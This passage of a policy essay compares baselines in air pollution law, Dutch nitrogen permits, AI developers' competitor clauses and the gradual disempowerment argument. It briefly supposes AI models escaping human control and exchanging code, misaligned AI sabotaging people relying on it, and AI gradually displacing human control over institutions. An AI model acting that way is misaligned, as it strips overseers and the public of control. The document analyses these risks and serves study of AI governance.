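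The count has to include small contributors, though, because emissions from sources too small to need one of these permits still use up the increment. When the EPA introduced the PM2.5 increments in 2010, it also created screening levels to reduce the work required for small effects. One of them exempted applicants from monitoring, but since a 2013 court decision the rule no longer allows that exemption for PM2.5. An exemption for small effects is harmless if officials still add those effects to the total, but otherwise it has the same weakness as the 5 per cent threshold in competition law.

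### Nitrogen on Dutch nature reserves

Manure gives off ammonia, and engines and furnaces give off nitrogen oxides. Some of this nitrogen settles on heaths and bogs, where it acts as fertiliser and helps grasses crowd out plants that need poor soil. A habitat's critical load is the amount of a pollutant that can settle there each year without a significant risk of damage.

Under Article 6(3) of the EU Habitats Directive, officials must assess any project that could significantly affect a protected site, alone or in combination with other plans and projects. They may approve it only if they are certain that it will not harm the site's integrity. The critical load helps them assess combined effects because a heath responds to all the nitrogen that lands on it, whoever emitted it.

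The phrase "in combination" doesn't specify how far back to count. In a dispute over a German power plant, a regional court included every project since December 2004, when the sites gained protection. It ranked projects by application date, so it ignored later applications even if officials had already approved them. It used a cut-off of 0.5 per cent of the critical load to decide how wide an area to examine. The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest administrative court, set that judgment aside, as its *Press release no. 38/2019 of 15 May 2019* (2019) reports.

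The more basic difficulty in the Netherlands was that no allowance was left. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* notes that deposition already exceeded the critical load at the sites in the leading Dutch cases. Verreijt (2024), in *Analysis and recommendations on article 6(3) Habitat Directive*, a report for a network of environmental inspectors, describes critical loads being exceeded throughout the EU.

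In 2015 the Dutch government started a national programme to reduce nitrogen deposition through cleaner barns and other measures. Officials could immediately let new projects use up part of the expected reduction. In *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment* (2018), the EU's highest court accepted that a national programme could in principle replace separate assessments of each project. But there had to be no reasonable scientific doubt that each project was harmless, and officials could not count on measures whose benefits were still uncertain.

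The Raad van State (Council of State), the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, applied that judgment on 29 May 2019 and struck the programme down as a basis for permits. The government had been granting permits on the basis of reductions it had not yet achieved. The town would make the same mistake if its residents held 60 decisions and the town hall admitted ten more systems because it expected to recover ten decisions within a few years. The residents would be unable to change course in the meantime, and might then be unable to recover the decisions.

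### Netting against an old permit

After 2019, companies relied heavily on internal netting. A company that wanted to change its operations compared the nitrogen the new project would emit with the nitrogen it already had permission to emit at the same site. If the new figure was no higher, the project could go ahead, and from 2020 it didn't need a nature permit.

The figure for comparison, called the reference situation, comes from the site's existing nature permit. If the site has no nature permit, the figure comes from the environmental permit in force on the reference date, the date Article 6 began to apply to the reserve concerned. A later environmental permit replaces that one only if it allows less harm.

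A permit can allow a company to emit much more than it actually does. Rendac, a company that processes animal carcasses, wanted to convert a boiler, add a biogas engine and change the running hours of its other engines. The province found that nitrogen deposition would not increase, but its reference situation included a fat-fuelled engine and a combined heat and power unit, neither of which was at the site. Deposition would therefore not rise above what the permit allowed, but it could rise above what was actually reaching the reserves.

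Rendac's reference situation also came from a 2017 permit, granted under the national programme that the judges later struck down. Environmental groups argued that reusing such a permit would carry the old error into a new decision.

On 18 December 2024, the Raad van State (2024) changed how officials must decide whether a project needs a nature permit. They must now assess the project's effects without subtracting the reference situation. The judges gave the example of a farm with three barns that wants to add a fourth and fit cleaner equipment in two of the old ones. Officials must assess the emissions of all four barns, not just the change in emissions.

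The farm can still use netting in the full assessment that follows, but it has to meet a condition called additionality. It can offset its own project with a reduction only if the reserve doesn't need that reduction anyway. Suppose a company in the town offers to give residents back control of the bus timetable in exchange for control of the school admissions rule. The residents hold 50 decisions and need 60, so they need the timetable back anyway, and the company can't use its return to justify taking the admissions rule. Under the salmon ruling, by contrast, the exchange might pass because it makes nothing worse.

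The Raad van State did not require officials to reassess every old permit. A company may still count unused room in a nature permit if it could build what the permit allows. For an older environmental permit, it may count only installations it has built, and those that have fallen out of use count only if it could restart them without a nature permit. The Raad van State acknowledged that netting against activities that stopped years ago can increase deposition, and it left provinces free to restrict the practice when they grant permits.

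### The number of permits and the position in 2026

The ruling also covers projects that began before it. The agriculture minister told parliament in a letter (Tweede Kamer, *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS*, 2024) that every project that had relied on internal netting since 1 January 2020 without a permit now needed one. The judges barred enforcement until 2030 against activities that had physically started before 2025 and had reasonably relied on the old rules.

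Nobody seems to have a reliable national count. Pigbusiness' *Brabant analyseert uitspraak Raad van State over intern salderen* reports about 800 affected applications in the province of Brabant. They include 249 where the province had refused a permit because the company didn't need one, and 393 that applicants had withdrawn after an earlier ruling. The true number there may be much higher, since companies did not have to contact the province. Dairy Global's *The Netherlands* reports that the farming magazine Boerderij counted at least 460 farms in Groningen, Gelderland and Friesland. Mondaq's *Drastic change of course in internal netting nature permit requirement after all* suggests tens or even hundreds of thousands of activities nationwide, but this is a law firm's loose estimate. The missing count is a drawback of the old rule, because officials can't count projects that never needed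 to apply for a permit.

In January 2025, a court in The Hague ordered the state to bring nitrogen deposition below the critical level in half of the vulnerable areas by 2030 (Provincie Flevoland, 2025). In *Natuurbeleid*, agriculture minister Wiersma (2025) announced a ministerial committee to help the affected sectors, which included housing, defence and airports as well as farming. New permits remained difficult to get. Provincie Utrecht's *Voortgangsrapportage vergunningverlening stikstof tweede halfjaar 2024* found the additionality condition very hard to meet in many places. A further ruling extended the new approach to land-use plans, according to Tweede Kamer's *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2026).

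The law is still unsettled. *Livestream zitting over verzoeken om prejudiciële vragen over Europese Habitatrichtlijn* (Raad van State, 2026) announces a hearing on 27 October 2026 about whether to send new questions on Article 6(3) to the EU's highest court, with a decision to follow. The questions arise from cases about Schiphol airport and a dairy farm. They concern when a changed business is still the same project, how much of it officials must assess, and additionality. In *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State* (2026), Wösten, a lawyer who campaigns for stricter limits, argues that officials issued far too many permits and that nature can't recover unless they cut some back. He says the minister opposes this.

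### Whose past sets the limit?

Both laws use past dates, but the American law sets its date for an area and the Dutch law for a permit holder. To see the difference in the town, suppose that on the opening date the town hall licensed twenty companies to take over three decisions each. Each company has taken over only one, so the residents still hold 80 decisions. Now every company applies to take over two more.

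An official who compares each application with the company's own licence finds no increase and approves all 20. The residents are left with 40 decisions and can no longer change course, even though the baseline stayed fixed and no company exceeded its licence. If the companies shared an allowance of 40 decisions, the official would approve only ten applications, because the companies already hold 20 decisions and each approval adds two.

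Fixing the date therefore stops the baseline from moving, but it doesn't stop officials from granting more entitlements than residents can tolerate. Once they have, a baseline tied to those entitlements makes the excess look normal, and even companies that never used their licences can insist on them.

Companies do rely on old permits when they borrow money and construct buildings, and few would invest if officials could withdraw permission whenever they revised a total. The five-year period before enforcement accommodates this. A town could reduce the conflict by granting licences that expire, or that lapse if unused. Either would be far easier to introduce before the suppliers arrive than after.

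### Objections to dates and limits

Any starting date is somewhat arbitrary. If a county was already smoky in 1977, its baseline includes that smoke. EPA set no separate increment for PM2.5 until *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010), so the PM2.5 baseline includes decades of earlier pollution. When people recognise a harm later, they are likely to accept more of it as the starting point.

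In the town, an official who started counting after the 10th system arrived and allowed 40 more would admit all 50. If the official instead worked backwards from the 60 decisions the residents need, they would allow only 30 more from that day and would still refuse the 41st system. The start date matters much less when someone has worked out what level is safe. If nobody has, an arbitrary fixed date is still better than one that moves with every approval.

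Early arrivals use up the allowance, even if a later supplier has a more useful product. The American rule reduces this problem a little by making early applicants use the best available controls, which leaves more room for others. A town could likewise insist on software that proposes a timetable for residents to approve, if that works nearly as well as software that sets one. Newcomers can also gain a place when an existing source cuts back. The town could auction the forty places or reopen them every few years, though an auction would favour rich suppliers and frequent changes would be disruptive. These problems concern fairness between suppliers, and residents keep their 60 decisions under any of these arrangements.

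Measuring from a fixed date can also hold sources responsible for changes they did not cause. In the grid worlds, an agent penalised for any change from the starting state took away a person's dinner. The Clean Air Act partly avoids this problem by counting industrial emissions against the increment, so wildfire smoke doesn't use it up. But people still breathe the smoke, so a limit on the total concentration is useful too.

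The town would need both limits for the same reason. If the county government again takes five decisions, an official who counts only AI systems would still admit forty, leaving the residents with 55. With a separate rule that residents must always keep at least 60, the official would stop after the thirty-fifth system. The thirty-sixth supplier might think it unfair to be refused because of something the county did. But the residents' ability to change course depends on how many decisions they keep in total, and refusing the application doesn't imply that the supplier caused the county's takeover.

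The most difficult objection is that a shared limit needs something to measure. Measuring even air pollution takes a lot of work. Officials can't use a monitor to identify which particles came from sources built after the baseline date, so they rely on emissions records and models, and an error in the baseline affects every later permit. But micrograms of PM2.5 from different plants can be added together. Human control has no such unit, and existing measures of human influence are much cruder. Losing control of the budget matters more than losing control of the bus timetable, so a supplier could respect a limit on the number of decisions while taking the most important ones.

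Air pollution law offers a partial answer by setting separate limits for different pollutants, periods and places, with the strictest for parks and wilderness. A town could likewise set a generous allowance for routine matters such as bus times, and a very small one for the budget, staff training and committee votes that residents need to take back control of other decisions. It could also let someone outside the permit office object when a system stays within the limits but does serious damage, as park managers can under air pollution law. People would dispute the categories and the numbers would be rough, but the official would at least have a total to check before approving the next system.

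## How AI developers measure the added risk of a new model

Nobody has set a shared limit, comparable to the increment in American air pollution law, on the risk from AI models. Large AI developers instead write and follow their own safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Several developers also consider what rival models can already do, so they may judge a new model by the risk it adds to the total.

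### Total risk and added risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, such as the chance that somebody will use AI in a mass-casualty attack next year. Marginal risk is the difference one model makes relative to a stated baseline. If the chance is 3 per cent without the model and 3.2 per cent with it (invented figures), the absolute risk is 3.2 per cent and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Testers can more easily check whether a model helps a novice more than a search engine does. A similar problem arises when an organisation wants to replace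 an existing process with AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that the correct answers needed to score both the process and the AI may arrive late, cost too much or never become known.

Other industries use relative standards too. A principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so if both are equally safe, passengers face the same total risk as before. A new AI model often joins models that people go on using, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than the others. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

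### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Chen and Alaga distinguish two kinds of baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used.

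The choice of baseline has little effect on how the first risky model is judged, but a large effect by the tenth. Suppose the risk in 2023 was 100 units, and a rule lets each new release raise the existing risk by up to 10 per cent.

| After release | Risk | Rise since the previous release | Rise since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
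| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If ten releases each raise risk by 10 per cent over the level before them, the most the rule permits, all ten pass with a post-AI baseline, and the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it began. With a pre-AI baseline and the same limit, the second release fails because the first two together raise risk by 21 per cent. Actual risk could rise more slowly or even fall, since people also use AI to defend against attacks.

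A developer can also pass such a test by taking smaller steps. A single release that added 21 per cent would fail, but two releases that each added 10 per cent would pass, even if they came out a week apart. A critic in an online debate about marginal risk made this point and added that increases from different companies accumulate. If ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent. A monthly limit for the whole industry would prevent both problems, but the critic had not seen anyone propose even a limit on the rate of increase.

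The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls this gradual increase "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. But it has doubts about fixing the baseline at a date such as 2023. A company that kept to a fixed baseline while its rivals did not could fall behind, and might be unable to continue without industry-wide or international standards. A fixed baseline also does not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

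A careful definition can avoid that last problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could stand in for scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of its baseline. This holds only AI at its 2023 level, not the rest of the world. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since then, it is cheaper in both the real and imagined worlds, so the comparison doesn't attribute that change to AI. The definition therefore works like a joint baseline in which the group is every better model since 2023. However, it requires imagining today's world without those models, which gets harder every year.

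A rise measured from a pre-AI baseline, like the town's fixed-date charges, reflects the state of the world and not one model's contribution. The tenth release in the table adds only about 24 of the 159 units. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask developers to abandon post-AI baselines.

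### The competitor clauses in October 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the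 overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. The company could adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released or developed a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change. Finally, it had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove that they were.

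Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but the new version still let the company lower security around a model if publicly available models had similar abilities and weaker security.

Meta used a but-for test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have each released a model that would let a small group build the same weapon, neither model meets this test, because the group could use the other one. Parfit's two gunmen present the same problem. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

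Microsoft and Amazon compared the help a model gives with the help people could already get from other tools. Microsoft's list of tools explicitly included open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to let a company take open models into account when it decides how to secure its own against theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. They found it less clear whether a company may also weaken the safeguards on a model's behaviour because a competitor's are weak.

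### When a laxer rival makes no difference

To use one of these clauses honestly, a company has to know that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly safeguarded, and that weakening its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. All of this is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Companies know even less about their rivals' models, and some keep their safeguards secret. Competitive pressure also gives them a reason to judge a rival's precautions harshly.

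Even with perfect information, a developer can weaken its safeguards without adding risk only if would-be attackers all use the least protected model. Suppose six companies each receive 1,000 requests a year for help with a dangerous task. Five of them block 99 per cent and the sixth blocks half, so 550 requests get through. If the five relax their safeguards until they block 51 per cent, slightly more than the sixth, 2,950 get through. But if everyone with a dangerous request knows about the sixth company's model and uses only that, 3,000 of the 6,000 requests get through, whatever the other five do.

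Matching a laxer rival is harmless only in the second case. According to Williams and colleagues, that case requires that attackers know about the risky model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They question the first two conditions, since attackers may use the best-known model or find an open model hard to set up. They think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone. OpenAI's clause rules out the relaxation in the first case, but only if the company can tell which case it is in.

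The argument is much weaker for accidental harms. An attacker may look for the least protected model, so the weakest safeguard can determine the total risk, but accidents happen wherever people use a model. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes a second group of users without making the first group any safer.

Structural risks, which come from the way AI changes institutions and incentives, may also grow with each deployment. In the town, a careless rival's system takes over one decision and the careful supplier's takes over another, so the rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the supplier's effect. Williams and colleagues think the argument is least plausible for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second could double the chance of an escape, and escaped models might also exchange code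 or make each other's behaviour worse.

Safety standards could fall in two ways. One careless company could trigger a rapid decline if the others followed it, or many small relaxations could add up without anyone noticing. Either could happen even if everyone remembered the earlier standards, whereas in shifting baseline syndrome people forget them. A company that relaxed its safeguards might face legal liability in courts that have replaced the but-for test for joint harm.

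### What one more developer adds

The critic in the forum debate compared developers to two biology laboratories, each with a 1 per cent chance per month of starting a pandemic. One laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse the other's. The critic also estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total were a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it would be unacceptable.

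One reply gives an example in which the share is far smaller. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI is safe. The risk of disaster is 72 per cent with one developer, 86.4 per cent with two and 89.28 per cent with three, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points.

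This is another case of overdetermined harm. Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add 2.88 points, but those additions sum to 8.64, less than a tenth of the total. Each developer's Shapley value would be 29.76 points.

The result is different when each developer's risk is small. If ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. Removing any one lowers it by 0.91 points, so the ten marginal figures sum to 9.1, close to the total. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide when the total is low, but a very misleading one when the total is high. The companies' clauses would apply when the total is high, because they take effect once a rival has already created a serious risk.

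The critic accepted that the first estimate had been naive, and noted another reason it could be too high. Developers use similar methods, so if those methods are unsafe, several companies may fail for the same reason, and removing one would change little. But an extra developer may push the others to take more risks, which a calculation that holds their behaviour fixed leaves out.

Another participant thought the critic had missed the real argument, which is that people join a cautious AI company because they expect to improve the odds of a good future, not because they expect to add only a little harm. The critic answered that the criticism was aimed at the use of marginal risk in official policy, not at any individual's reasons for taking a job. The claim that a company adds little risk and the claim that it does good need separate evidence, because either can be true without the other.

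### The case for taking rivals into account

A company that shows restraint alone may achieve very little. If it spends a year building better safeguards while others release equally capable models without them, attackers can use the others' models. The careful company may also lose customers, staff and influence. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that certain safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations adopt them.

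This is a replacement claim, like the one about coal in Wyoming, and it too depends on how many others hold back.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can reduce the total risk. He compares the world with one in which Anthropic didn't exist, and he thinks its example leads other companies to adopt better safety practices. As evidence, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice.

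But he also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race towards better safety practices. Since Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, the improvement in safety doesn't seem to justify the added speed. The disagreement is partly about the baseline, which is a world without Anthropic. Developers in that world might have been less careful but also slower, and we can't tell from stories about recruitment which difference matters more.

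### Anthropic's 2026 policy

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. The competitor clause was an exception to this commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made the behaviour of other developers central to it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

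Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others continue. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's current policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in light of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Other companies' risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but if every company reasons this way, each treats the total risk as fixed even though they are all helping to raise it.

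The new policy also has safeguards against misuse of the marginal risk argument. Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a serious risk even if its marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk analysis, it must publish how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Readers can then see both the absolute risk and the comparison, which few other baselines allow, but no level of absolute risk requires the company to stop.

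Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If one careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. Under this policy, a supplier in the town would hold back if it had no rivals or if all its rivals were careful, but could go ahead if one careless rival was about to install a system.

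Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it remains free to do more than the policy requires, and it has done so. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

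A company in close competition can slow down on its own, at least for some weeks. Whether the delay lowers the total risk depends partly on what its rivals do during it. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation setting speed limits for the industry. Such limits would weaken the replacement claim, because a rival could no longer simply use the time a careful company gave up.

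### OpenAI's framework in 2026

OpenAI also held back in August 2026, when it paused certain advanced training, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its concern to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks.

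The company also announced that it would rewrite its safety framework, which contained the competitor clause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. A rival that skipped such monitoring would save that money, and this kind of pressure makes competitor clauses attractive.

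OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This kind of threshold depends on what the model can do, so it doesn't change when a rival releases a similar model. A competitor clause affects the safeguards a company requires once a model meets the threshold, so those safeguards can change even when the threshold is fixed.

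### Misuse clauses and control clauses

Many of the explicit comparisons with other models concern misuse. The table gives Anthropic's provisions as of December 2026 and the other companies' as of October 2025.

| Provision | Baseline | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold for new weapons | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | misuse |
| Anthropic, marginal risk analysis | the risks from other developers' AI | any catastrophic risk |
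| Anthropic, threshold for automated AI research | the expected and the fastest past rate of progress without much help from AI | misuse and loss of control |
| OpenAI, competitor clause | a rival's system with weaker safeguards | any risk the framework tracks |
| Google DeepMind, security levels | public models with weaker security | mainly misuse after theft |
| Meta, critical threshold | the world without this particular model | catastrophic scenarios, such as a biological attack |
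| Amazon, weapons and hacking thresholds | public research and existing tools | misuse |

Anthropic's plans are less certain where the risks to human control are greatest. It expects to keep meeting its industry-wide standard for known chemical and biological weapons, though it can't guarantee this against attackers who adapt. It has a similar expectation for high-stakes settings where misaligned AI might sabotage the people relying on it. For AI that can automate research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about safety.

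Anthropic's threshold for automated research also raises the problem of choosing a baseline. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, a measure of AI development ordinarily grows 9-fold in a year. At the doubled rate it grows 81-fold, as much as in two ordinary years.

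In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies if AI tools only keep progress at its old rate. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, but stays at a factor of 9 with it. The rate is then double what it would have been without AI, since two years of progress at a factor of 3 make a factor of 9. But it is no higher than in the past, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate is not a strong sign of that. For judging human control, though, the comparison with a world without AI tools is more informative. People could hand over most of the research to AI while the pace stayed the same, and only that comparison would show how far progress had come to depend on AI.

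These frameworks are poorly suited to slower losses of control. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable for harms that could be severe, large in scale, and either sudden or irreversible, often with little warning. Anthropic's policy likewise covers only catastrophic risks and leaves effects on society to other work. This division is sensible for a policy about weapons and sabotage. But software that sets a town's bus timetable can't build a weapon or sabotage a laboratory, so it and the other forty-nine systems would stay below every threshold in the table, whichever baseline the assessor used.

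## The gradual disempowerment argument and its baseline

Software that sets a town's bus times can work exactly as designed and still take a decision away from people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small replacements like this could permanently end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. If they are right, an assessor who inspects each system separately may find no fault with any of them, so the evidence has to come from society-wide comparisons.

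### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that large societal systems, such as markets and governments, mostly give people what they want. They call this alignment, the same word used for AI systems. They don't think it happens automatically. Markets have supported trades that most people now find repugnant, and states have seized property and revoked rights.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two sources of alignment. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering a system, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for human work and thought. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers educated and productive, even if it never holds an election. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need for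 people may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI can do the work, the need for people shrinks, which weakens implicit alignment. Explicit alignment weakens too, because a strike has little force when the employer can replace the strikers with software, and people without wages have less money to spend on products they approve of. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as content that keeps people scrolling, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

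Kulveit and colleagues then argue that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A remedy in one of these areas may also move the problem to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but the state no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. An economist who assumes the state stays the same would count the payments as a full repair. If all these systems drift away from human interests, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes at all.

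### The comparisons behind each step

The opening claim compares today's institutions with what people want, so it needs no baseline date. The claim about implicit alignment is harder to test because it compares existing states with states that don't need their people. The closest real examples are rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less. This evidence is useful but limited, because even oil states need human police, and they differ from other states in many ways besides their income.

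The argument that AI's arrival leads to lost human influence requires a joint baseline, which considers all firms' use of AI together. One firm that replaces its accountants with AI hardly changes a government's tax revenue, but all firms doing so could change it a great deal. Each firm can also claim that a competitor would take its place if it held back. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, so a single firm's restraint might achieve little.

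"Gradual Disempowerment" also describes a loss that begins before any system arrives. Someone who expects AI to take over translation within five years has little reason to train as a translator now, and employers have little reason to pay for the training. When the translation system arrives, few people can do the job. An assessor who uses the day before its arrival as the baseline will treat that shortage as normal and conclude that the system filled a gap. The non-deployment baseline also misses this loss, because keeping one system out of use would not supply the translators who were never trained.

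### Richer and less in control

Relative disempowerment means people still have a lot, perhaps more than ever, while their share of influence falls. Absolute disempowerment means they can no longer secure what they need. Kulveit and colleagues describe both for each of their three systems.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | people live well on investments or state payments, while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions | people can't afford basic necessities in a wealthy economy |
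| Culture | human art flourishes, but AI creates and selects most of what circulates | people can't follow the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | services improve and elections continue, but voters affect little | the state ignores people's interests, and they can't understand its laws |

Their cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live.

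Relative disempowerment has a fixed-date baseline because it compares people's present share of influence with their share in the past. Absolute disempowerment needs no date because it compares people's condition with a minimum. Similarly, the town's residents need 60 decisions regardless of how many they held before. In the economy, the minimum is necessities such as food and shelter. For culture and the state, it must also include some freedom and understanding, which makes it harder to define.

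The amount of goods people control can grow while their share of the total shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, and people decide how to use 80 of them. Later it produces 1,000 units, and people decide how to use 100. People now control a quarter more than before, so anyone comparing incomes will see progress. But their share has fallen from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, and AI systems direct nearly everything else.

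People's share of spending matters even if everyone is better off, partly because some things are in fixed supply. Suppose people and AI-run businesses all spend the same fraction of their budgets on renting land. If people's share of spending falls from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, so does their share of the land. If they need a fifth of the land to feed themselves, they will go hungry even though the economy has grown tenfold. Kulveit and colleagues list competition for land, energy and raw materials among the routes from relative to absolute disempowerment.

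The example leaves out ownership. People who own land could refuse to rent it out, or could grow rich from the higher rents. How well that protects everyone else depends on property law and taxation, which are set by a state that people may be losing their influence over.

A falling share doesn't always mean lost control, though. Software in the town might start making 400 decisions that nobody made before, such as setting a separate price for every bus seat at every minute of the day. The residents would still make their original 100 decisions, but their share would drop from 100 to 20 per cent. They could change how the town is run as easily as before, provided those 100 decisions still included the budget, the staff and the committee votes.

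Neither comparison settles whether a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's influence by a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). A low number describes only the present. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

### Labour's share and consumers' share

Kulveit and colleagues cite two American figures to show that people still drive the economy. Labour has received about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of GDP. People therefore account for most of both supply and demand.

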